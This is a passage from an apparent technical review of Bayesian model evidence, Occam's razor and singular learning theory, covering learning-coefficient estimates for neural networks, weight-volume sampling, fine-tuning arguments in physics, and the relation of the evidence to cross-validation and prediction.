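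They report the test accuracy that most of the perfectly fitting networks share, and compare it with the accuracy gradient descent reaches. The table gives the results for their basic architecture on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten classes. The last column is the error rate of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Data | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Ratio of error rates |
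|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 1.7 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 2.0 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 2.2 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 1.7 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 1.6 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 1.4 |

The gap in accuracy shrinks as the data grow, from 30 to 13.5 points on digits and from 27 to 9 on clothing. Pakman and colleagues think this reconciles Peleg and Hein's result with work by Yang and others (2026), who used more data and found that the most common networks that fit the data often do as well as trained ones, or better.

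The reconciliation is only partial. Any gap in accuracy tends to narrow as both methods improve, but on digits the error rate of random sampling rose from 1.7 to 2.2 times that of gradient descent. With small-batch training, the gap grew between 300 and 600 images in three of the six combinations of data and architecture. The networks also differ greatly from ordinary ones, whose weights vary continuously. This evidence suggests that the architecture accounts for a large part of generalization and that gradient descent adds something beyond volume.

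### The local learning coefficient

Researchers cannot count the parameter settings that fit the data in a network with millions of weights, so they examine the neighbourhood of one trained setting. Watanabe's learning coefficient λ is the exponent that describes how fast the volume of nearly optimal parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance shrinks. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) defines the same exponent for the neighbourhood of a single minimum. Each halving of the tolerated loss adds roughly λ bits to the description of the weights. A smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves the exponent unchanged, so the objection that rescaling the weights can change the measured volume does not apply to it.

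To estimate it, they let the weights wander. Starting from the trained network, they take gradient steps with added noise, as if sampling from a flattened posterior, and include a pull back towards the start. If L_N is the average loss over N examples and β is the power to which they raise the likelihood, the estimate is

Nβ × (average L_N while wandering − L_N at the start).

This is the method behind WBIC, confined to one neighbourhood, and in theory β should be 1/ln N.

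The estimates are accurate where the exact learning coefficient is known. It is known for deep linear networks, which multiply several matrices together, and Lau and colleagues' estimates matched it for networks with up to 100 million parameters. *From Global to Local* uses deep linear networks to compare samplers, and the most accurate ones adapt the step size to each weight.

Nobody knows the true local learning coefficient of an 18-layer image network, so Lau and colleagues compared estimates from different training settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, which carries over more of each previous step, all gave lower estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most of these runs, so it could not have distinguished them.

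Estimates for large language models are harder to interpret. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. Their estimates were in the hundreds, which they call unrealistic. Sampling became unstable at β = 1/ln N, so they set Nβ to 30 instead.

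A quadratic loss shows one reason why such estimates come out small. If the curvature in some direction is h and the pull towards the start has strength g, a converged sampler adds

½ × Nβh / (Nβh + g)

to the estimate. Apart from the factor of ½, this is a term in MacKay's effective number of parameters, with g as the prior precision. Urdshals and colleagues used g = 300, so a direction reaches half of its full contribution only at a curvature of 10, and much flatter directions hardly count. They also ran the sampler for only 100 to 200 steps, which may be too few for it to explore even the directions that do count.

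Raising Nβ reduces the bias in the estimated coefficient only slowly. According to *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026), the bias falls as 1/ln(Nβ), so halving it would mean raising Nβ from 30 to 900. Larger values also slow the sampler and make the estimate noisier. The paper proposes estimating the coefficient at several values of Nβ and extrapolating to the limit. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) adds that estimates can be negative if training stopped short of an exact minimum, because the sampled weights may then reach a lower loss than the starting point.

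### The chance of drawing a trained network

An exponent describes how the volume shrinks but not how large it is. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume itself. They take the region around a trained network where the relative entropy of the outputs stays below 0.01 nats, and calculate the probability that weights drawn from the initialization distribution would land in it. For the Pythia model with 31 million weights, the estimate is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸).

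The method estimates the volume by choosing random directions from the trained weights and measuring how far one can go along each before the outputs change too much. With n weights and a uniform measure, the volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of that distance. With 1,000 weights, a distance 1% longer than another contributes about 21,000 times as much to the average. The average therefore depends on rare, very long distances that a sample almost always misses, so the estimate is nearly always too small, by millions of orders of magnitude for large networks.

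Scherlis and Belrose reduce the error by sampling flat directions more often, using curvature information that the training algorithm has already collected. Because the method very rarely overestimates the volume, a larger estimate is almost always more accurate. The size of the remaining error is unknown.

The Pythia figure corresponds to a description of about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits commonly used to store one. Part of the excess may come from underestimating the volume. Trained weights may also be unlike typical draws from the distribution used to initialize them, which would make that distribution an inefficient code for them.

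The comparisons between networks are more informative than the totals. Scherlis and Belrose trained image classifiers with 3.4 million weights and poisoned one by also rewarding wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted the training data but generalized worse. Its volume was larger than the other network's for much of the training, but fell below it at about 30,000 steps and was smaller at the end. The losses on the validation images and on the separate set also diverged sharply at about 30,000 steps. They could detect the difference using only ordinary test images.

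Scherlis and Belrose found that the volume scaled as the tolerance to the power of about n/2, as it would for a regular model. This disagrees with the low learning coefficients that other researchers report. They suggest that their use of relative entropy or the Gaussian prior may be responsible. The sampling may also contribute. If the good weights form a valley, a random direction almost always climbs out of it, so the measured distance shrinks as the square root of the tolerance and the estimated exponent is n/2 even when the true one is smaller.

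### Rounding the weights

Hinton and van Camp's idea implies that a network with a large volume should still work when its weights are coarsely rounded. Urdshals and colleagues gave this a theoretical basis for singular models. They prove that, if the model contains the true distribution, there is a two-part code that is longer than that distribution's own code by the penalty in Watanabe's theorem, up to a bounded term. The sender and receiver agree on a list of distributions dense enough that every distribution in the model is within about 1/N of an entry, in relative entropy. An entry gets a shorter codeword the more parameter volume surrounds it, so the code favours the distributions that the architecture produces most often. Balasubramanian's construction would treat all entries as equally likely.

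The proof concerns a code that nobody would use in practice, so they added an informal argument about rounding. If the rounded values are a distance h apart, each grid cell has a volume of h^d for d weights. The cell has to fit inside the region where the loss rises by at most ε, whose volume is about ε^λ. The number of bits needed per weight is therefore about

(λ/d) × log₂(1/ε).

They tested the relation on Pythia models saved at different points in training. They rounded every weight to one of n evenly spaced values and found the smallest n that kept the increase in loss below 0.5 nats per token, where a token is a word or part of one. An increase of 0.5 nats is substantial, since it lowers the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token by about 40%. For each model, the smallest n rose linearly with the estimated learning coefficient, with R² of at least 0.98 over the checkpoints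 they included in the fit.

Both quantities increase during training, so some of the correlation would appear for any two measures that grow steadily. The argument predicts that the number of bits, and therefore the logarithm of the number of values, is proportional to λ, whereas the observed relationship is linear in the number of values itself. The two are hard to tell apart over a short range. The predicted size is far off, because the formula gives less than a millionth of a bit per weight when λ is in the hundreds and the model has billions of weights. The experiment thus supports using the estimates to rank checkpoints of one model, but not to calculate how far a model can be compressed.

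Other forms of compression gave weaker results. When Urdshals and colleagues replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, networks with higher coefficients mostly tolerated less compression, but the relation levelled off late in training for the 6.9-billion-weight model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight gave the expected trend. Adding the same noise to every weight gave a more complicated one, probably because the weights change in size during training. Removing attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier words, produced curves too irregular to compare with the coefficient.

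## Whether the evidence justifies Occam's razor and predicts new data

The volume of weights around a trained network matters in practice mainly because it may indicate how well the network predicts new data. People rely on the evidence in the same way for models of every size, assuming that choosing the model with the highest evidence applies Occam's razor and leads to good predictions. Both assumptions hold only under certain conditions.

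### Short formulas and small volumes

The evidence penalizes a theory only for the spread of its predictions, however long its formula is, whereas Occam's razor usually favours the theory that takes fewer words or symbols to state. General relativity is mathematically far more elaborate than Newton's law with an adjustable exponent, but it incurs no Occam penalty on Mercury's orbit because it allows only one value for the shift in the perihelion.

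The evidence can therefore favour a longer law over a shorter one. Suppose a short law, y = θx, allows θ any value between −50 and 50, and new data narrow it to a range of width 0.1. Its Occam factor is 0.001. A longer law has four constants, but earlier experiments have measured them so well that the new data only halve the plausible range of each. Its Occam factor is 1/16, so if the two laws fit equally well, the evidence favours the longer one by about 60 to 1. This is one way Bayes' theorem can contradict Occam's razor, as Jaynes warned in 1979.

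Any penalty on long formulas has to come through the prior odds. The Sure Thing hypothesis, which predicts one sequence of data with certainty, shows how much those odds can matter. For 20 coin tosses there are 1,048,576 such hypotheses, one for each sequence. If they share their prior probability equally, their average gives every sequence a probability of 1/1,048,576, as the fair coin does, so the data can never favour the group over the fair coin, or the reverse.

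MacKay cites a practical use of prior odds in Patrick and Wallace's study of the geometry of ancient stone circles, about which people have proposed extremely elaborate theories. Patrick and Wallace set each theory's prior odds by the length of the computer program needed to decode data encoded with it. MacKay calls this a second sort of Occam's razor, and notes that the evidence matters more than the prior odds once there are enough data.

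Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, tested two forms of Occam's razor together: the evidence, and a prior that favours very simple formulas such as a constant. They scored each formula by the sum of its log evidence, approximated with BIC, and its log prior probability. They then generated noisy data from known formulas and searched for the formula with the best score.

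With 100 points from one of these formulas, the true formula had the best score at low noise. From a noise standard deviation of about 0.6, a wrong formula had the best score for some data sets, and above 2 this happened for nearly all of them. Above about 3, most of the formulas the search visited were trivial. Predictions were close to the best possible at low noise, where the search had found the right formula, and at high noise, where the choice of formula hardly mattered. They were noticeably worse only in between. The true formulas came from the same prior that the search used, which favours the method, although Fajardo-Fontiveros and colleagues also tried one formula from outside that prior.

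### Whether a Bayesian needs another razor

In a 1996 passage that Fowlie quotes, the statistician Radford Neal wrote that Bayesians "needn't concern themselves with Occam's Razor", because Bayesian inference automatically applies whatever is valid in it. Neal also advised against deliberately limiting a model's complexity when the problem is evidently complex. If a simple model beats a complex one, he argued, the sensible response is to find out what the simple model captured and build a better complex model.

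An experiment by Rasmussen and Ghahramani supports this advice and shows that it depends on the prior. They generated 24 noisy points from a step function, which jumps from −1 to 1, and fitted sums of sines and cosines of increasing frequency. When they gave the coefficients of all frequencies the same prior width, the evidence peaked at about six frequencies and then fell. When they made the prior variance inversely proportional to the cube of the frequency, the evidence levelled off instead. Adding frequencies no longer changed the predictions, so there was no reason to stop at six. The six-frequency model with equal priors had also predicted, with high confidence, a dip between data points where the step function has none.

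Rasmussen and Ghahramani then fixed the number of frequencies at 200 and treated the rate of shrinkage as unknown. The evidence was highest at a power of about 3. A smaller power allows rougher curves and a larger one forces smoother ones, so the razor still applied, but to the smoothness of the curves instead of the number of terms. MacKay's splines had behaved the same way. One can therefore use the largest model available if its prior describes plausible functions. Finding such a prior may be harder than choosing a number of terms.

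The computer scientist David Wolpert objected in the 1990s that the Bayesian argument for Occam's razor assumes what it is supposed to prove. In the coin comparison, if the fair coin and the coin of unknown bias start with even odds, and the unknown bias has a uniform prior, then biases between 0.49 and 0.51 have a prior probability of 51%, while biases between 0.59 and 0.61 have 1%. The preference for the fair coin therefore comes partly from giving a single distribution the same prior probability as a whole family.

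One could try to remove the preference by setting the prior odds in proportion to the number of distinguishable coins in each model. With 100 tosses, this favors the unknown bias by about 12.5 to 1, which roughly cancels its Occam factor. With 10,000 tosses the odds would have to be 125 to 1, so they could not express a fixed belief about the coin. The Occam factor eventually outweighs any fixed odds. Wolpert's objection still limits the conclusion, because the argument covers only how to treat an exact law that already has a definite share of the prior probability. It does not show that nature tends to follow such laws.

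### Fine-tuned theories in physics

Physicists use a similar argument against theories that match experiment only if their parameters have very precise values. The best-known case is the *hierarchy problem*. The Z boson, one of the particles that carry the weak nuclear force, has a mass of about 100 GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass. The Planck scale, where quantum effects on gravity should become important, is about 10¹⁸ GeV. In some theories, quantum corrections would push the Z boson's mass towards the Planck scale without a nearly perfect cancellation.

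Fowlie compares two toy models with one unknown parameter, μ. In the first, which has no corrections, the squared mass of the Z boson is μ². In the second it is Λ² − μ², where Λ is the Planck scale. Both models have the same prior, uniform in the logarithm of μ. The second model gives the observed mass only if μ² agrees with Λ² to about one part in 10³². Almost none of its prior probability lies in that range, so the Bayes factor is about 10³² to 1 in favour of the first model.

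Changing the priors can remove this penalty, but Fowlie finds the necessary changes contrived. One could widen only the first model's prior, but it would have to cover about 10³² times as many orders of magnitude as the second model's. One could give both models a prior that favours large values of μ, but then both would predict a mass near the Planck scale and be equally bad. Or one could concentrate the second model's prior on exactly the value of μ that works, which resembles the Sure Thing hypothesis.

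The size of the factor depends on treating μ as a fundamental quantity independent of Λ. Both models can produce any mass below the Planck scale, so a physicist who put the same prior directly on the mass would find no difference between them. That prior would mean expecting μ to lie extremely close to Λ, which would be reasonable only if some deeper theory connected the two.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder rejects such arguments in *Screams for Explanation* (2018), and Fowlie quotes several of her objections. She argues that a theory needs only one value for each parameter, so a probability distribution over the values is unnecessary structure that Occam's razor itself should remove. The physicist James Wells argued in 2025 that calling parameter values improbable makes sense only if some random process set them.

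Fowlie replies that the probabilities describe what physicists know, and that they are not part of the theory and imply no random process. A physicist who does not know μ needs a distribution to express that ignorance, however μ got its value. This answers the objection that fine-tuning arguments require universes to be drawn at random, but it does not determine which distribution to use.

Hossenfelder also objects that these calculations don't penalise a theory for the extra assumption, often a new symmetry, that makes it natural. Fowlie accepts that prior odds could cancel the Bayes factor, but points out that they would have to be about 10³² to 1 in favour of the fine-tuned theory, far higher than most scientists would assign on grounds of plausibility. Natural theories such as supersymmetry can also lose evidence because they typically predicted new particles within reach of the Large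 Hadron Collider, which experimenters have not found.

*Naturalness, Extra-Empirical Theory Assessments, and the Implications of Skepticism* (2018) leaves open where to draw the line between large and extreme fine-tuning. The Bayesian calculation doesn't require such a line, because the penalty rises smoothly with the precision required. A parameter that must be tuned to one part in ten lowers a theory's log marginal likelihood by 2.3 nats, which other evidence can easily outweigh, while tuning to one part in 10³² lowers it by 74 nats.

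### The evidence as a running score of predictions

The product of successive predictions in the free-fall example gives the evidence for any model:

p(D) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × ... × p(x_N | x₁, ..., x_(N−1)).

The evidence is the product of the model's probabilities for each observation given the earlier ones. For a coin with a uniform prior on its bias, the probability of heads, heads, tails is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. Reordering observations that are independent given the parameters can change the individual factors but not their product.

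The evidence therefore measures how well a model predicts, but it gives the first predictions as much weight as the last, so poor early predictions still lower it after the model has learned to predict well. In the test of whether a mean is zero, widening the prior from τ = 1 to τ = 10 divides the evidence for an effect by almost ten. If the first measurement is 0.25, that measurement alone accounts for a factor of seven. By the hundredth measurement the two priors give almost identical predictions, and continue to, so which prior had the higher evidence no longer matters for predicting the next measurement.

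AIC estimates how well a fitted model would predict a new data set of the same size. On average, the best fit has a higher log-likelihood than the best distribution in the model by half a nat per parameter on the data used for fitting, and a lower one by the same amount on new data. The best-fit log-likelihood therefore overestimates the log-likelihood on new data by one nat per parameter, which AIC subtracts.

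The log evidence includes a model's prediction losses from learning its parameters. After i observations, a regular model with d parameters loses about d/(2i) nats on the next prediction because its parameters are still uncertain. Over N observations, these losses sum to about (d/2) ln N, which is the BIC penalty. At N = 100, an extra parameter adds 0.005 nats to the loss on the next prediction, but about 2.3 nats to the total so far.

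The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used AIC in 1994 to argue that simplicity matters because it improves predictive accuracy, not because simple theories are more likely to be true. A false model can predict better than a true one. Suppose the true mean is 0.05 and there are 100 measurements of variance 1. Compared with knowing the true mean, assuming that it is zero increases the expected log loss by 0.00125 nats per new measurement. Estimating it from the data increases the loss by 0.005 nats on average, because the error in the estimate is usually larger than 0.05.

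AIC detects small effects that help prediction more often than the evidence does, but it also adds more parameters for effects that do not exist. If the true mean is 0.2 and N = 100, estimating the mean gives a quarter of the expected squared error of assuming zero. AIC still keeps the zero in 28% of samples, and the evidence with prior standard deviation τ = 1 keeps it in 56%. If the true mean is zero, AIC adds the useless parameter in 16% of samples, however many measurements there are. The evidence adds it in 3% of samples at N = 100 and 0.2% at N = 10,000.

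Grünwald and Roos describe the *switch distribution*, which comes close to combining the strengths of both. It lets a predictor start with a simple model and change to a larger one when there are enough data to estimate the additional parameters. The poor predictions the larger model would have made early on then do not count against it.

Forster and Sober also raised a logical objection to the Bayesian account. Every straight line is a parabola whose quadratic coefficient is zero, so the straight-line hypothesis cannot be more probable than the parabola hypothesis that contains it. This is correct, but Bayesian comparisons use a different pair of hypotheses. One says that the coefficient is exactly zero, and the other gives it a continuous prior over a range. Because that prior assigns zero probability to a coefficient of exactly zero, the second hypothesis does not effectively contain the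 first, and either can be more probable.

### Averaging over every way of holding data out

Cross-validation measures prediction directly. The analyst holds out some observations, fits the model to the rest and scores its predictions of the held-out ones, then repeats this with other choices of what to hold out. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, proved an exact link to the evidence. Let S(p) be the average log-probability per held-out observation, over all possible ways of holding out p of the N observations. For data whose order carries no information,

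ln p(D) = S(1) + S(2) + ... + S(N).

The proof averages the log of the product of one-step-ahead predictions over every ordering of the data. In a random ordering, the observation in position i follows a random set of i − 1 others, which is the same as holding out N − i + 1 observations and predicting one of them. Suppose two coin tosses come up heads and tails, and the prior on the probability of heads is uniform. Holding out both tosses gives S(2) = ln(1/2), and holding out one gives S(1) = ln(1/3). Their sum is ln(1/6), which is the log evidence.

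The evidence is thus a sum of cross-validation scores for training sets of every size, including zero. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to have validation sets as large as the whole data set. Fong and Holmes calculate that a tenth of the terms come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5% of the data. They suggest dropping the terms with the smallest training sets.

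Fong and Holmes tried this on 100 points scattered around a straight line, comparing a constant, a line and a parabola. They gave the slope and the quadratic coefficient a Gaussian prior and varied its variance. The table shows the line's advantage over each alternative, in nats. For the last three columns, they drop training sets smaller than the stated share of the data and rescale the results to match the full evidence.

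| Prior variance | Alternative | Full evidence | From 10% | From 50% | From 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Constant | 3.25 | 3.41 | 3.66 | 3.79 |
| 1 | Constant | 2.56 | 3.03 | 3.55 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | Constant | −1.99 | 2.89 | 3.53 | 3.71 |
| 0.1 | Parabola | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| 1 | Parabola | 1.54 | 1.13 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 10,000 | Parabola | 6.12 | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

With the widest prior, the full evidence wrongly favors the constant. Training on a tenth of the data corrects this and almost removes the prior's influence. But the true model's advantage over the parabola shrinks as the training sets grow, and at 90% it is less than a fifth of a nat. With that much data, the parabola's extra coefficient barely harms predictions, so a predictive score cannot give a strong reason to leave it out. This is why holding out one observation at a time does not reliably find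 the true model, even with unlimited data. Fong and Holmes cite a result that, for linear models, the held-out share must approach 100% as the data grow to find the true model reliably.

### When higher evidence goes with worse predictions

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, looked for cases in which the model with the higher evidence predicts worse. In their clearest example, the true curve is a sum of sines and cosines up to the ninth frequency, with coefficients that tend to shrink as the frequency rises. They compared a model with nine frequencies and one with three, and gave every coefficient a standard Gaussian prior. With 100 data points, the log evidence was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, which gives odds of about 65 billion to one in favor of the small model. Yet the large model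 predicts better from about 50 data points onward, although its evidence remains lower until there are 297.

They propose the *conditional evidence*, which scores a model only on the data left after training on the first part, as a partial Bayes factor does. When they trained on 85 points and scored the models on the other 15, the large model led 28.9 to 11.45.

The example does not contradict MacKay's proof about the true model, because the high-frequency coefficients were much smaller than expected under the standard Gaussian prior. When Lotfi and colleagues replaced that prior with one that shrinks in the same way as the true coefficients, the nine-frequency model did well in both small and large samples.

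MacKay discussed in 1992 why evidence and test error might disagree. Some of the reasons don't count against the evidence. Test sets are noisy, and the model with the highest evidence is probably, but not certainly, the best. Two models can also make identical predictions after training but differ in evidence, because one of them could have predicted many more data sets before training. Test error usually measures the single best fit, while the evidence concerns the whole posterior.

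The reason for the disagreement that MacKay found most interesting is that all the models may be poor. The disagreement is then useful. For example, researchers who restored blurred images with maximum-entropy methods got very unsatisfactory results when they set the smoothing by Bayesian rules. These results exposed a bad prior, and the search for a replacement led to better methods. If the researchers had tuned the smoothing on test error alone, they might never have noticed the problem.

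Lotfi and colleagues object that searching for models with higher evidence can overfit. They fitted curves with a *Gaussian process*, a prior over smooth functions, and used a small neural network to set the centre of that prior. Adjusting the network to maximize the evidence moved the centre onto the training points, and the predictions elsewhere were poor and overconfident. This is a gradual version of the Sure Thing hypothesis. A proper calculation would also have put a prior on the network's weights and averaged over them.

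*PAC-Bayes* bounds limit the error on new data with a stated probability, and for some models with a bounded loss, higher evidence gives a tighter bound. For example, if the loss per observation always lies between 0 and 4 nats, and the log evidence of 1,000 observations averages −1 nat each, the bound guarantees with 95% confidence that a random draw from the posterior will lose at most 2.6 nats per new observation on average. This guarantee is weak, and it holds only for a model chosen in advance. Comparing k models adds ln k to the complexity penalty, and the guarantee no longer holds if the prior is adjusted continuously to fit the data.

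Lotfi and colleagues also compared 25 image-classification networks of different depths and widths. With a narrow prior on the weights, networks with higher evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. With wider priors this correlation became increasingly negative, although the width of the prior barely affected accuracy. The conditional evidence tended to be higher for more accurate networks at every prior width, except among the largest networks, which were overconfident.

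This experiment tests the evidence less directly than the curve-fitting example does, because it used the Laplace approximation, which accounts for only one peak of the posterior. Lotfi and colleagues illustrate the problem with an observation whose mean is sin w, where w has a uniform prior between −α and α. As α grows, the number of peaks grows as fast as the prior density falls, so the true evidence stays roughly constant. The Laplace approximation still counts one peak, so it falls in proportion to 1/α. Tuning the prior to maximize the evidence restored a positive relation overall. For one family of networks, this required a separate prior width for each layer, an improvement MacKay had also found in 1992.

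Kirsch (2024), in *On Bayesian Model Selection*, replies that the conditional evidence is closely related to ordinary cross-validation, and that cross-validation is often more reliable for predicting new data. Unlike cross-validation, the conditional evidence scores the held-out observations jointly. A coin model with a uniform prior gives two heads in a row a probability of 1/3, because the first head makes the second more likely. Scoring each toss separately gives 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. Kirsch recommends the joint score for tasks where the model keeps learning as it predicts. Kirsch also shows that, in a small linear regression, the evidence, the conditional evidence and cross-validation can all fail to identify the best predictor.

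### When every model is wrong

If none of the models is true, their posterior probabilities cannot be the chances that they are correct. The evidence still measures how well each model predicts each observation from the earlier ones, and with enough data it usually selects the model closest to the truth in relative entropy. But this can fail when there are many models or parameters.

Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen showed in 2017 that the evidence can fail to favour simple models even in linear regression. They tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, the inputs and the output were all exactly zero, and on tails, the point had the usual noise. The model wrongly assumed the same noise level for every point. The data had no outliers and the best available model was simple, yet as the sample grew, the posterior favoured larger and larger models that described the data worse and worse.

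As a simplified example, suppose the true curve is flat at zero, the easy points are exact, and the hard points have noise of variance 1. The best single distribution in the model is a flat curve with noise variance 0.5, which loses 1.07 nats per observation. A better prediction comes from averaging over many wiggly curves, each with noise variance 0.1, that all pass through zero at the easy points and scatter around the truth with variance 0.9 elsewhere. The averaged prediction is narrow at the easy points and wide at the hard ones, as it should be, and loses only 0.59 nats per observation.

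Each wiggly curve predicts badly on its own, with a loss of about 4.5 nats. The evidence depends on the average of their predictions, so it can favour a model full of bad curves over one that contains the best curve. An analyst who then picks a single curve from the posterior gets a bad one. The effect occurs only if there are enough parameters for the curves to keep differing at new points as data arrive, so it fades if the number of parameters stays fixed while the sample grows.

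To fix this, Grünwald and van Ommen raise the likelihood to a power below 1, as WBIC does, which gives the prior more influence. They choose the power by testing how well single curves drawn from the posterior, instead of their average, predict each next observation. On their data, this gave small powers once the wiggly curves began to dominate, and the method performed much better than standard Bayesian inference.
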